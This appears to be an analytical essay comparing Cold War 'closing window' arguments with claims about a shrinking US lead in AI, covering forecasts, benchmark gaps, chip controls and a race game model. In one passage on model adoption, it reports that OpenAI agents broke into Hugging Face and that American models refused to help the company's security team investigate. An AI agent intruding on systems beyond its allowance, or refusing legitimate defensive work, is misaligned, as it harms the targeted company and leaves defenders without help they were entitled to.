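Some Americans wanted to attack the Soviet Union before the United States lost its nuclear advantage. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly suggested starting a war to compel peace, and the State Department disowned his speech. A few days later the air force suspended General Orvil Anderson, the head of its war college, who had told a reporter he could destroy the Soviet Union's atomic bases within a week. President Truman told the country that preventive war was a weapon of dictators.

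#### NSC 68 and the year 1954

The main official response to the shrinking lead was *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council strategy paper of April 1950. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff, led the group that wrote it. The group considered four courses: carrying on as before, withdrawing from the world, going to war, and rapidly building up the strength of the United States and its allies.

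NSC-68, the 1950 US strategy paper, took the case for war against the Soviet Union seriously and called one of the arguments for it "powerful". It rejected war partly on moral grounds, but its military objection was just as strong. American bombers could do terrible damage, yet the Soviet army would probably still be able to overrun most of Europe and Asia, so America's window was much smaller than its lead in bombs implied. A committee of the Joint Chiefs had also reported in May 1949 that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, as the historian David Holloway recounts.

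The planners tied their recommended build-up to a date. According to *Excerpts from NSC-68*, they expected the Soviet Union to have 10 to 20 atomic bombs in mid-1950 and 200 by mid-1954. They assumed about half would reach their targets. They called the point at which the Soviet Union would have 200 bombs "a critical date", because 100 explosions would seriously damage the United States (quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"*). Officials soon called 1954 the "year of maximum danger".

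The planners' estimate of the number of Soviet bombs was close to later estimates of about 150 in 1954. But most Soviet bombers could reach the United States only on one-way flights, so far fewer than 100 bombs would probably have arrived. The planners' view of Soviet intentions was less well supported. The National Security Council paper warned that once Moscow thought a surprise attack would work, it "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". That is possible, but the ability to attack is poor evidence of a plan to do so.

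Truman approved the build-up only after North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. American military spending rose from $13.1 billion that year to $46.6 billion in 1954, so Korea was at least as important as NSC 68. After China entered the war, the administration moved its target date for readiness from 1954 to 1952. In 1953, President Eisenhower dropped the idea of a peak year, arguing that the country needed a defence it could afford indefinitely.

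The Soviet Union did not attack in 1954. This doesn't prove that the warning was wrong, because the United States had rearmed by then, which was the warning's purpose. A forecast of danger is very hard to test after people have acted on it. The example still has admirers in the AI debate. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), Eric Schmidt's think tank, republished the paper, and SCSP's *Preface* calls it "one of the defining documents of the Cold War".

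#### How the balance affected policy

The United States never launched a preventive war, but Trachtenberg found that expected shifts in power influenced its policy throughout these years. In Van Evera's summary, officials in 1950 and 1951 thought the country was weak and growing stronger, so they avoided confrontation and planned no military probe if the Soviet Union cut the roads to West Berlin. By 1952 the build-up was well under way, and they planned to send such probes and to fight a general war if the Soviets attacked the city.

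Some officials went further as the new advantage began to look temporary. In September 1953 Eisenhower asked his secretary of state whether duty to future generations required America "to initiate war at the most propitious moment". He was thinking through the problem rather than ordering a plan, and his administration formally rejected preventive war in late 1954. Van Evera counts the absence of war as a failed prediction of his theory. He attributes it to the heavy losses a war would have brought and to Americans' expectation that the Soviet Union would catch up with them but not overtake them.

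### China's bomb

In the early 1960s the United States might have been able to stop the nuclear programme of China, a much weaker rival. President Kennedy thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. In July 1963 he told his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest. American officials also studied air strikes, and sabotage by agents from Taiwan.

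In April 1964 Robert Johnson of the State Department's policy planning staff argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected a Chinese bomb to change the military balance much less than Kennedy had feared, since China would still be far weaker than the United States and would have strong reasons not to use it. Bombing would probably delay the programme by only a few years, and Americans could not be sure they had found all the important sites. On 15 September President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested one on 16 October.

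The doubts about intelligence were justified. American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium, so an attack on the suspected plutonium plant would not have prevented it.

China has not used a nuclear weapon in war since the test, and within eight years an American president visited Beijing to improve relations. Washington was right to expect that it could tolerate a Chinese bomb. But the bomb did reduce America's freedom to confront China, and presidents have had to be more careful ever since, especially over Taiwan. Fearon's declining state fears this kind of loss, but Washington accepted it because the alternatives looked worse.

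### The window of vulnerability

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had large missiles that each carried several accurate warheads. Nitze was now a leading critic of arms control, and he and others warned that the Soviets would soon be able to destroy most of America's roughly 1,000 Minuteman missiles in their silos. The president would then have to choose between giving in and using less accurate submarine missiles against Soviet cities, knowing that the Soviets could destroy American cities in return. Ronald Reagan campaigned on this "window of vulnerability" in 1980.

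The planned remedy was a new missile, the MX, based so that the Soviets could not easily hit it. One plan would have shuttled 200 missiles among 4,600 shelters in Utah and Nevada. Reagan cancelled that plan, Congress disliked his alternatives, and in January 1983 he gave the problem to a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired air force general.

The Scowcroft Commission reported in April that the silos were vulnerable but it was a mistake to consider them alone. Submarines at sea would survive any attack. The Soviets would also have great trouble destroying both the bombers and the silos. If they launched everything at once, their submarine missiles would hit the bomber bases more than 15 minutes before their land-based missiles reached the silos, and the United States could launch its Minutemen in between. If they delayed the submarine missiles so that everything arrived together, most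 of the bombers on alert would have time to take off after the land-based missiles were launched.

The commissioners nevertheless recommended putting 100 MX missiles into existing silos, where they would be as exposed as the missiles they replaced. They argued that this would show national resolve and help in arms talks. Congress eventually paid for 50. The MX program continued after the main public argument for it no longer applied, much as the Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had passed.

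The episode shows how a real weakness can be mistaken for a window. Soviet missiles could have destroyed many American silos, but that would not have let Moscow win a war or safely dictate terms. A claim that America is losing its lead in one part of AI, such as open-weight models, should also be weighed against the country's other strengths.

### Do states jump through their windows?

In *Windows of Opportunity* (1984), the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow asked whether states act before a window closes, and answered that they often do not. One of his cases is Germany, which had a better chance of defeating France in 1905 than in 1914. In 1905 Russia had just lost a war to Japan and was in the middle of a revolution, so it could have done little to help France. Germany picked a diplomatic quarrel with France over Morocco but did not attack.

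States have let other windows close without attacking. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In 1969, after border clashes with China, Soviet officials sounded out foreign governments about attacking China's nuclear sites, but no attack followed. An article in Military Strategy Magazine finds that declining states usually respond to a rising rival by strengthening themselves, for instance by buying weapons and conscripting soldiers.

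This evidence seems to conflict with the historian A. J. P. Taylor's famous remark, which both Fearon and Van Evera quote, that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. But both could be true, because a large share of wars may begin with a state that fears decline even though few such states begin a war. Anyone who studies only wars will miss the states that feared decline and did not start one.

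Some of Van Evera's evidence has this weakness. He tested his theory on Japan in 1940–41, Germany under Hitler, and the United States in 1950–54, and he chose them partly because their windows were large or changed over time. Cases chosen this way can't show how often windows lead to war, but they can show how a window affects decisions. For instance, Hitler's ideology called for expansion to the east, but he attacked France first, partly because he thought his advantage there would not last.

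Defenders of the theory also have good replies to Lebow. Van Evera claims only that windows make war more likely, and a cause can matter without being enough by itself. He points out that Lebow's earlier book, *Between Peace and War*, found that fear of decline was a major motive in several international crises. Trachtenberg's evidence shows that a window can affect planning and diplomacy without leading to war. And Fearon's condition predicts peace when the decline is small or war would be very damaging. But nobody can measure p₁, p₂ and c beforehand, so analysts may be tempted to choose values afterwards that fit whatever happened.

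Failing to act before a window closes can also be a terrible mistake. In 1933 Britain and France together spent about twice as much on arms as Germany, while Hitler assured Europe that he wanted peace. By 1937 Germany was spending about twice as much as they were. Joseph Goebbels, the Nazi propaganda minister, later said that France should have attacked while Germany was weak. This is the best historical case for early action. French leaders could see Germany rearming, though they did not know what it would lead to, and they could have acted with far smaller losses than France suffered in 1940. Early actions that went badly, such as Germany's in 1914, mostly lacked this combination of clear evidence, a usable advantage and tolerable losses.

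### From war to investment and trade controls

Americans who say the US lead in AI is shrinking mostly want more spending, faster construction and tighter export controls. Fearon's condition is about war, so it does not apply directly to these measures.

The biggest difference is that the winner of a war in Fearon's model keeps the stake for ever, while an export control usually only delays a rival. With the same δ of 0.9, an extra tenth of the stake in every later period is worth 0.9 to B today, but the same gain in the next period alone is worth only 0.09. Delaying a rival is therefore worth much less than stopping it, unless the leader can use the delay to gain something lasting, which supporters of controls need to identify.

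Early investment is easier to justify than early war because it costs less and often pays for itself. A power station is useful even if China never catches up. Many proposals for AI investment can be justified without a closing window, and a false deadline can make them worse by favouring whatever a government can buy quickly.

Trade controls also differ from weapons because using them can make them less effective. If Washington blocks sales of advanced chips to China, Chinese chipmakers gain customers who have nowhere else to go, and the American advantage may shrink faster. A government that expects to lose its advantage anyway therefore has good reason to use it now, but one whose advantage would otherwise last may do better to keep the threat in reserve.

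The problem of promises applies well to AI. China cannot guarantee today how it would use AI if it took the lead, and the United States cannot guarantee that it would relax its controls in return for good behaviour. Fearon's remedy is hard to apply because a country cannot hand back what its engineers have learned the way it can hand over territory. On the other hand, the states in his model divide a fixed stake, while China and the United States can both gain from better medicines or cheaper software. The more of AI's value comes from such shared gains, the less each side loses when the other advances.

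It is also unclear which country is in decline. The United States has the motive to act early if Chinese laboratories are catching up, but China has it if AI is about to improve itself and American laboratories are ahead. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, considers the second case and argues from Fearon's work that approaching superintelligence brings a significant risk of war. That conclusion depends on rivals believing both that the shift in power is coming and that force could stop it.

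Trade controls can create a window that a rival feels it must use. In July 1941, after Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina, the United States cut off Japan's oil. Japan had enough for two years at most. Its navy was briefly stronger than America's in the Pacific, but its leaders knew that new American ships would soon end that advantage. Prime Minister Hideki Tojo warned in November that "two years from now we will have no petroleum for military use". When others wanted more time for analysis, the army chief of staff refused to spare four or five days. Van Evera finds no sign that Japan's main policymaking group ever seriously discussed Japan's chances of beating a country with about ten times its industrial power.

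The embargo was only one cause of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and its army was already planning to expand southwards in 1940. Chips are also needed less urgently than oil. A navy without fuel has to stay in port, while a laboratory short of chips can still train smaller models, find more efficient methods or rent computing power abroad.

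## What is said to be closing in AI, and does the evidence support it?

Americans who warn that time is running out in AI often give a date or a number of months, so it is possible to check some of their forecasts. Five of the best-known claims span nine years:

- **Eric Schmidt, November 2017.** Schmidt told a security conference that China would catch up with America by 2020 and be better by 2025, according to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).
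- **Leopold Aschenbrenner, June 2024.** In the essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher expected AGI in about 2027. He warned that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they greatly improved their security.
- **Dario Amodei, January 2025.** Anthropic's chief executive expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027. According to Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, chip controls would largely decide whether China had such AI too.
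- **Anthropic, May 2026.** In the policy paper Anthropic's *2028* (2026), the company argued that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months if they acted soon.
- **Chris Brose, September 2026.** Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, said that a country that fell behind in AI might never catch up. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quoted the remark in the *Washington Post*. Brose gave no date.

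Both of Schmidt's dates have passed, and China did not meet them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI models, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States. Schmidt took the dates from China's 2017 plan but overstated its goals, since the State Council aimed to lead in only some technologies by 2025. His own assumption, in the same talk, was that America would stay ahead for five more years and that China would then catch up "extremely quickly". That was a better guess, because American companies were clearly ahead at the end of 2022 and DeepSeek was close behind them two years later.

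Aschenbrenner's 24-month period ended in June 2026. Nobody has shown publicly that Chinese spies obtained the key methods or a leading model, although a successful theft might stay secret. It isn't clear that DeepSeek needed spies to build R1, since OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. Aschenbrenner's view of chips has held up less well. He thought China's existing manufacturing process was good enough, and that the main limit on the largest data centres would be building and powering them.

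Amodei's period runs to the end of 2027, and the two claims from 2026 are too recent to check against events.

### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic tied its window to particular policies. In its first scenario, Washington tightens chip controls, pays for better enforcement, stops large-scale distillation and promotes American AI abroad. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. American laboratories release an advance that year that China does not match until 2029 or 2030. Democracies use the time to set rules for AI and to repair weaknesses in their software.

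In the second scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open or relaxes the controls, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for the difference by adopting AI faster. Its military hackers get into more American infrastructure, and cheap Chinese models spread through Huawei and Alibaba data centres, especially in poorer countries.

Anthropic does not think the contest has a finish line. It describes four fronts: model capability, use of the models at home, their spread abroad, and political stability while the economy changes. It considers model capability the most important.

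The scenarios leave out two other plausible futures. China could stay within a few months of the US despite strict American policy, because Chinese engineers found better methods. It could also fall further behind for lack of chips, even if Washington did little. Anthropic paired strict policy with a long American lead and lax policy with a short one, so it assumed the effect of policy that it needed to demonstrate. The company would also benefit commercially from the measures it proposes.

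### How far behind are Chinese models?

Estimates from 2026 range from a couple of weeks to about eight months. Much of the difference depends on which tests the estimators use.

In May CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre for AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, it was only about two months behind. CAISI assumed that model *i* has an ability θᵢ, that task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. It fitted these values to the results of many tests, then matched V4 Pro to an American model of about the same ability, GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

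| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
| Repairing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2, not public) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| Translating programs between languages (PortBench, not public) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
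| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 46% | 32% |

DeepSeek's model did as well as the others in mathematics, where none of them had much room left to improve. It did much worse on hacking and on the two tests whose questions are not public. Developers can't easily train for questions they haven't seen, so those two tests are probably a better guide to general ability. CAISI's overall scores imply that GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had a 50 percent chance of solving.

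CAISI belongs to a government with an interest in the answer, so it is reassuring that the agency chose its tests before it saw the results. But it gave five fields equal weight, and a different weighting would produce a different estimate of the lag.

Press reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record low of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-run China Daily, reported a gap of about 3 percent. These are differences in scores, which don't convert easily into time. On a test that nearly every good model passes, a lag of many months may show up as only 2 or 3 percent.

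On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. In July 2025, a new version of Alibaba's Qwen3 scored about two points below Grok 4, an American model released the same month. DeepSeek's V3.2, released that December, scored about nine points below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released two weeks earlier. Anyone extrapolating from the July gap would have expected it to close within months.

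Epoch AI has found that the best open-weight models in 2026 are on average four months behind the best closed ones. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, but Chinese companies also keep some models closed, so this lag only approximates the gap between the US and China.

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released five weeks after Anthropic launched Fable 5, prompted the lowest estimates of the US lead. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks* reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind only Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute had declared that China had caught up. Until then, American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates of six to 12 months, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35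 tests that Moonshot itself published, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026).

British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test, those models took full control of the target in about 20 of 41 cases, and K3 did so in none. These results cover only hacking, so they don't show that K3 was equally far behind in other fields.

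Release dates can also make the gap look smaller than it is. A LessWrong comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, gives the example of Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026 and slightly outscored Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The gap looked like less than two months, but Anthropic already had the much stronger Mythos model in February and had not released it. The commenter put the true gap at about six months.

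These measures suggest that the gap narrowed between early 2025 and mid-2026 but did not disappear. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that a Stanford study had concluded that China had "nearly erased" the American lead. By late November, however, the gap was expected to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models might drop as much as nine months behind, under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

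Sentinel, a forecasting group, gives a 73 percent chance that some Chinese model will score 160 on Epoch AI's index by March 2027, about nine months after Fable 5. Sentinel treats a score of 160 as the level of Fable.

### A chip gap that is growing

The mechanism behind the closing-window argument is clearest for chips. Its proponents say American export controls work only while Chinese laboratories depend on foreign chips. They conclude that Washington should use the controls before Chinese factories can supply those laboratories, because the controls will then lose most of their force.

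The production figures suggest that this is some way off. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, which found that Huawei would produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei's output could grow by half and the ratio would still halve if Nvidia's tripled. The comparison leaves out other Chinese chipmakers, but also the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. China can't buy the machines that print the finest circuits, and it can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

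Graylin argues that the controls have sped up the development of Chinese alternatives, which he places one to two generations behind the best foreign products. Anthropic answers that Beijing's main chip programmes began years before the controls did. Both could be right, since the controls gave Chinese chipmakers more customers, but those chipmakers have not yet caught up.

The American advantage in chips is growing, but the usual claim that time is short depends on a shrinking advantage. In Fearon's terms, China is the declining side. If the US government looked only at these figures, it would have little reason to hurry, because its position would be better next year.

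Anthropic has other reasons for urgency. It expects AI to be powerful enough by 2028 to change the military balance, so stricter controls in 2029 would come too late even if the chip lead had grown. It also worries about the chips that China smuggles or rents. Finally, Amodei thought that a developer would need millions of chips to build AI smarter than almost everyone, and China could reach that number while still far behind America. These arguments are reasonable, but they depend on when such AI arrives, which is much harder to forecast than Huawei's output.

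Anthropic also cites an estimate that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened the controls. This allows a rough check on Anthropic's figure of 12 to 24 months for America's lead. Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold each year. At that rate, a rival with an eleventh of the compute could match today's best American model after ln 11 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 1.7 years, or 21 months. If its compute also doubled each year, the rival would need about 14 months. Anthropic's range is therefore plausible if chips are what holds China back. The calculation assumes that the rival learns each new method as soon as the leader does and gets no other help.

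### Why Chinese models are closer than Chinese chips

Chinese laboratories do get other help. In 2025 Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Some explanation is needed for how they stay within months of the frontier while spending so much less.

American companies complain most about distillation. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers, and quotes a Chinese state-owned outlet that called the practice a "back door". The Decoder thinks K3's weak hacking results support such allegations. American companies train their public models to refuse many hacking requests, so a laboratory that learned from their answers would have fewer hacking examples to copy. This is suggestive, but K3's developers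 may have put less effort into training it to hack.

Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. He points out that researchers in China publish more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers, and that laboratories everywhere distil their own models and one another's. Those facts show that Chinese researchers can innovate, but not that they avoid copying. A talented laboratory would probably learn more from a stronger model's answers than a weak laboratory would. Still, distillation alone can bring a follower close to the leader but not ahead of it, which should reassure Americans.

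Chinese companies also get hold of American chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that Chinese records show $3.8 billion worth of servers arriving from Malaysia between April 2024 and June 2025, while Malaysian records show only $0.6 billion worth exported to China. At the recorded prices of $80,000 to $150,000 each, the difference amounts to about 21,000 to 40,000 servers. The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling, but it resembles proven cases. American prosecutors have separately charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. These figures are consistent with Amodei's argument in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. American law did not then prevent Chinese companies from using restricted chips in data centres abroad, and according to the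 *Financial Times*, which Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their main models in South-East Asian data centres full of them.

Open models spread methods between the US and China in both directions. Aschenbrenner noted that an early Chinese model copied almost all of its design from Meta's Llama 2. By 2026 the American company Cursor had built a coding model on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model. Graylin infers that America will quickly absorb most Chinese advances, which would make a Chinese lead less dangerous than many people fear. His inference holds only while Chinese companies keep publishing, and Anthropic sees signs that they are starting to keep their best models private.

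Theft is the most serious risk, because a thief who copied a finished model would erase the lead in a day. Aschenbrenner feared that China would steal an AI capable of doing AI research and use it to start its own recursive self-improvement. The chip gap would still matter after such a theft, because a country with a tenth of the compute could run far fewer copies of the model.

Building faster does not stop any of these leaks, and a company that builds a better model sooner also gives its rivals something better to distil or steal. The shrinking lead is therefore a good argument for stronger security and better enforcement, but a weak one for building faster.

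### Could self-improvement make a lead permanent?

Brose's argument depends on recursive self-improvement. Thiessen contrasts AI with Soviet missiles, which America could always match by building more of its own. Self-improving AI would improve faster and faster, so a rival might never catch up. Amodei argued more cautiously that a temporary American lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage".

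The recent rate of progress gives some idea of how much a lead matters. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if the leader is *m* months ahead, its models can handle tasks 2^(m/3.6) times as long as the follower's models can.

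| Lead | Ratio of task lengths | Follower's time horizon when the leader's is 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 | 12.5 hours |
| 8 months | 4.7 | 5.8 hours |
| 12 months | 10 | 2.7 hours |
| 24 months | 102 | 16 minutes |

The larger ratios are sensitive to the doubling time. METR put the time horizon at about an hour in March 2025, and growth from one hour to 27 hours in 20 months means a doubling every 4.2 months. At that rate, a 24-month lead corresponds to a time horizon about 50 times longer. However, METR's newer tasks are harder, so the one-hour and 27-hour figures aren't strictly comparable.

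Task length is also a poor measure of national power. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks, and a model that fails half the time needs someone to check its work. A team with weaker models can split a long job into shorter ones. A country whose AI handles tasks 100 times as long will not have 100 times the output or 100 times the military strength, because those also depend on factories, electricity and trained soldiers.

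The table also shows that fast progress does not make a lead permanent. If both countries improve at the same rate, an eight-month lag stays at eight months. The lag grows only if the leader improves faster. Suppose the leader's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the follower's every 4.5. The lag then grows by only 2.4 months a year. If the leader improves twice as fast as the follower, the lag grows by six months a year. Brose's permanent lead requires the leader to improve much faster than the follower for years, and therefore requires that the leader's methods don't leak.

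There is little sign of this yet. Epoch AI found that progress at the frontier sped up by about 90 percent in April 2024. Each month of lag has since represented nearly twice as much improvement, but the number of months has not grown steadily. Stewart reports that frontier models could not yet automate AI research in Epoch AI's newest test, though they already do a growing share of it. Aschenbrenner himself gave an example of a lead that did not last. Google seemed far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was a serious competitor a year and a half later. AI could not do much research then, so the example does not rule out Brose's scenario. A lag that widened year after year while American laboratories automated more of their work would be strong evidence for it.

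A very large American lead could also look to China like a closing window, as Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out.

### Could one country's systems become the world's standard?

Some people worry more about whose models are most widely used than about whose are best. Customers build products on a model, train staff to use it and buy chips and data centres to run it. If switching is expensive, the supplier whose models spread first may keep its customers and influence the rules they follow. For this reason, Anthropic wants America to lock in American technology abroad now.

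Chinese models have spread. Graylin reports that in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese. Developers had downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 variants. Part of the appeal is that these models give users control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face in July, leading American models refused to help its security team investigate because the work resembled hacking. According to *China has subverted the AI race* (Cain, 2026), the team used China's GLM-5.2 instead because it could run that model on its own machines.

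American companies are far ahead in revenue, however. Stewart cites annual revenue of about $65 billion for Anthropic and $40 billion for OpenAI, while six leading Chinese companies together earned about $11 billion from AI. Revenue understates China's position because a model can be very influential without earning anything, but downloads overstate it because many people try a free model only once.

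The weak point in the argument is how easily customers can switch models. Graylin notes that the most popular model among Cursor's users changed nearly every month in 2025. If customers switch that easily, a country that loses the market this year can win it back with a better product. OpenRouter and Cursor attract people who like to compare models, and a hospital or a ministry would move more slowly. But the pattern makes a permanent standard in models look unlikely.

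Data centres are more durable. A government that builds its national AI system on Huawei's chips will probably keep them for years, and its engineers will learn Huawei's software. This window is real, but it concerns hardware sales, and a country could lose those sales while having the best model in the world. The chip figures also cast doubt on it, because Huawei has few chips to export if it cannot meet demand at home. Anthropic answers that smuggled and rented American chips could serve China's own market and free Huawei's for sale abroad.

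### How much would a lead be worth?

Graylin and Bauschard both think that people who talk about the AI race exaggerate what its winner would gain. Graylin's most practical objection is that armed forces adopt software slowly. Approving a model for classified American military work can take more than a year. He cites reports that planners of recent operations against Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If the armed forces use models that old, they can't exploit a lead of eight months. Anthropic claims that a government could put a new ability into the field "in weeks, not years", but it is describing what is possible rather than what the Pentagon does. Faster approval might therefore add more to American military strength than a few extra months of lead.

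Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make such delays irrelevant. His analogy is the Gulf War of 1991, when the American-led coalition, with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, defeated the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would be worth as much as the coalition's, and an eight-month lead would be worth about seven years. The analogy makes the large assumption that laboratories could also test the new weapons, and factories build them, ten times as fast.

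Bauschard mainly objects that "lead" has no clear meaning. One country may have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem, while the other has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He quotes Amodei's warning, in a September 2026 essay, that Chinese projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with drones. Drones need minerals, factories, engineers and supply lines as well as software, and Bauschard does not think Amodei has shown how a better model leads to domination. He would ask whether any given lead works outside tests, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will survive the next release.

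One reply that meets most of these conditions comes from computer security. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find software weaknesses and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners first, and Firefox's makers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Chinese hackers might have found those bugs before anyone fixed them. The advantage in finding bugs may last only months, and Graylin notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well as Mythos. But the bugs remain fixed after the lead is gone, so even a brief lead can produce a lasting benefit. Supporters of export controls need to identify gains of this kind, which are easier to defend than a promise of permanent dominance.

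Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's essay. Amodei fears that AI may escape human control, but when he writes about China he assumes that AI will obey whichever government owns it. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh factories, armies and alliances, it isn't obvious that the American government would control it either. Aschenbrenner and Amodei would answer that this is why a lead matters, because the country in front can use some of that time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner thought a two-year lead would leave time for this and a two-month lead almost none. Amodei likewise argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. On that reasoning, American companies can be more cautious if their lead is CAISI's eight months than if it is DeepSeek's two.

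## How is a rival likely to respond if one side hurries?

If one side hurries, its rival might hurry too, try to stop the leader by force, or decide that the race is not worth the danger. The rival's choice depends largely on how bad it thinks coming second would be. Americans who want their country to hurry often assume instead that China will race whatever the United States does.

### A game with two countries

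The numbers in this example are invented. Two countries are developing a powerful AI, and each can be careful or hurry. The chance of disaster is 5 percent if both are careful, 20 percent if one hurries and 35 percent if both do. If they avoid disaster, each has a 50 percent chance of winning if both made the same choice, while a country that hurried alone has an 80 percent chance. Each country values winning at 1, disaster at 0 and its rival's victory at r.

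To find what a country can expect, multiply the chance of avoiding disaster by the average value of winning and losing:

- Both are careful: 0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r)
- It hurries alone: 0.80 × (0.8 + 0.2r)
- It is careful while the rival hurries: 0.80 × (0.2 + 0.8r)
- Both hurry: 0.65 × (0.5 + 0.5r)

| | Rival is careful | Rival hurries |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0, be careful | 0.475 | 0.16 |
| r = 0, hurry | 0.64 | 0.325 |
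| r = 0.8, be careful | 0.855 | 0.672 |
| r = 0.8, hurry | 0.768 | 0.585 |

If r is 0, losing is as bad as disaster. Each country then does better by hurrying, whatever its rival does. If the rival is careful, hurrying gives it 0.64 instead of 0.475, and if the rival hurries, 0.325 instead of 0.16. Both countries therefore hurry and end with 0.325 each, although they would have had 0.475 each if both had been careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

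If r is 0.8, losing is disappointing but tolerable, and care is better whatever the rival does. The technology is just as dangerous as before, so the result changes because of beliefs about losing. With these numbers, the switch comes when r is about 0.52. Persuading a government that second place means ruin can therefore start a race even if nothing about AI changes.

The two countries may also disagree about r. If one puts it at 0 and the other at 0.8, the first hurries, the second stays careful, and both face a 20 percent chance of disaster. If American officials fear coming second more than Chinese officials do, this may be closer to the present situation than a two-sided race.

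How much a country gains by hurrying matters too. If a country that hurried alone had less than about a 59 percent chance of winning, instead of 80 percent, being careful would be better even with r at 0.

### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race among n teams. Each team chooses any safety level, s, between 0 and 1, and gets a random capability between 0 and μ. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Instead of r, the model uses "enmity", e, which equals 1 − r.

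Suppose that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more than losing, so the team gains εse/μ. But it wins 1/n of the time anyway, and each of those wins is now slightly more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

**s = μ/(en)**, or full safety if this comes to more than 1.

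Armstrong and his co-authors also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | μ | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's |
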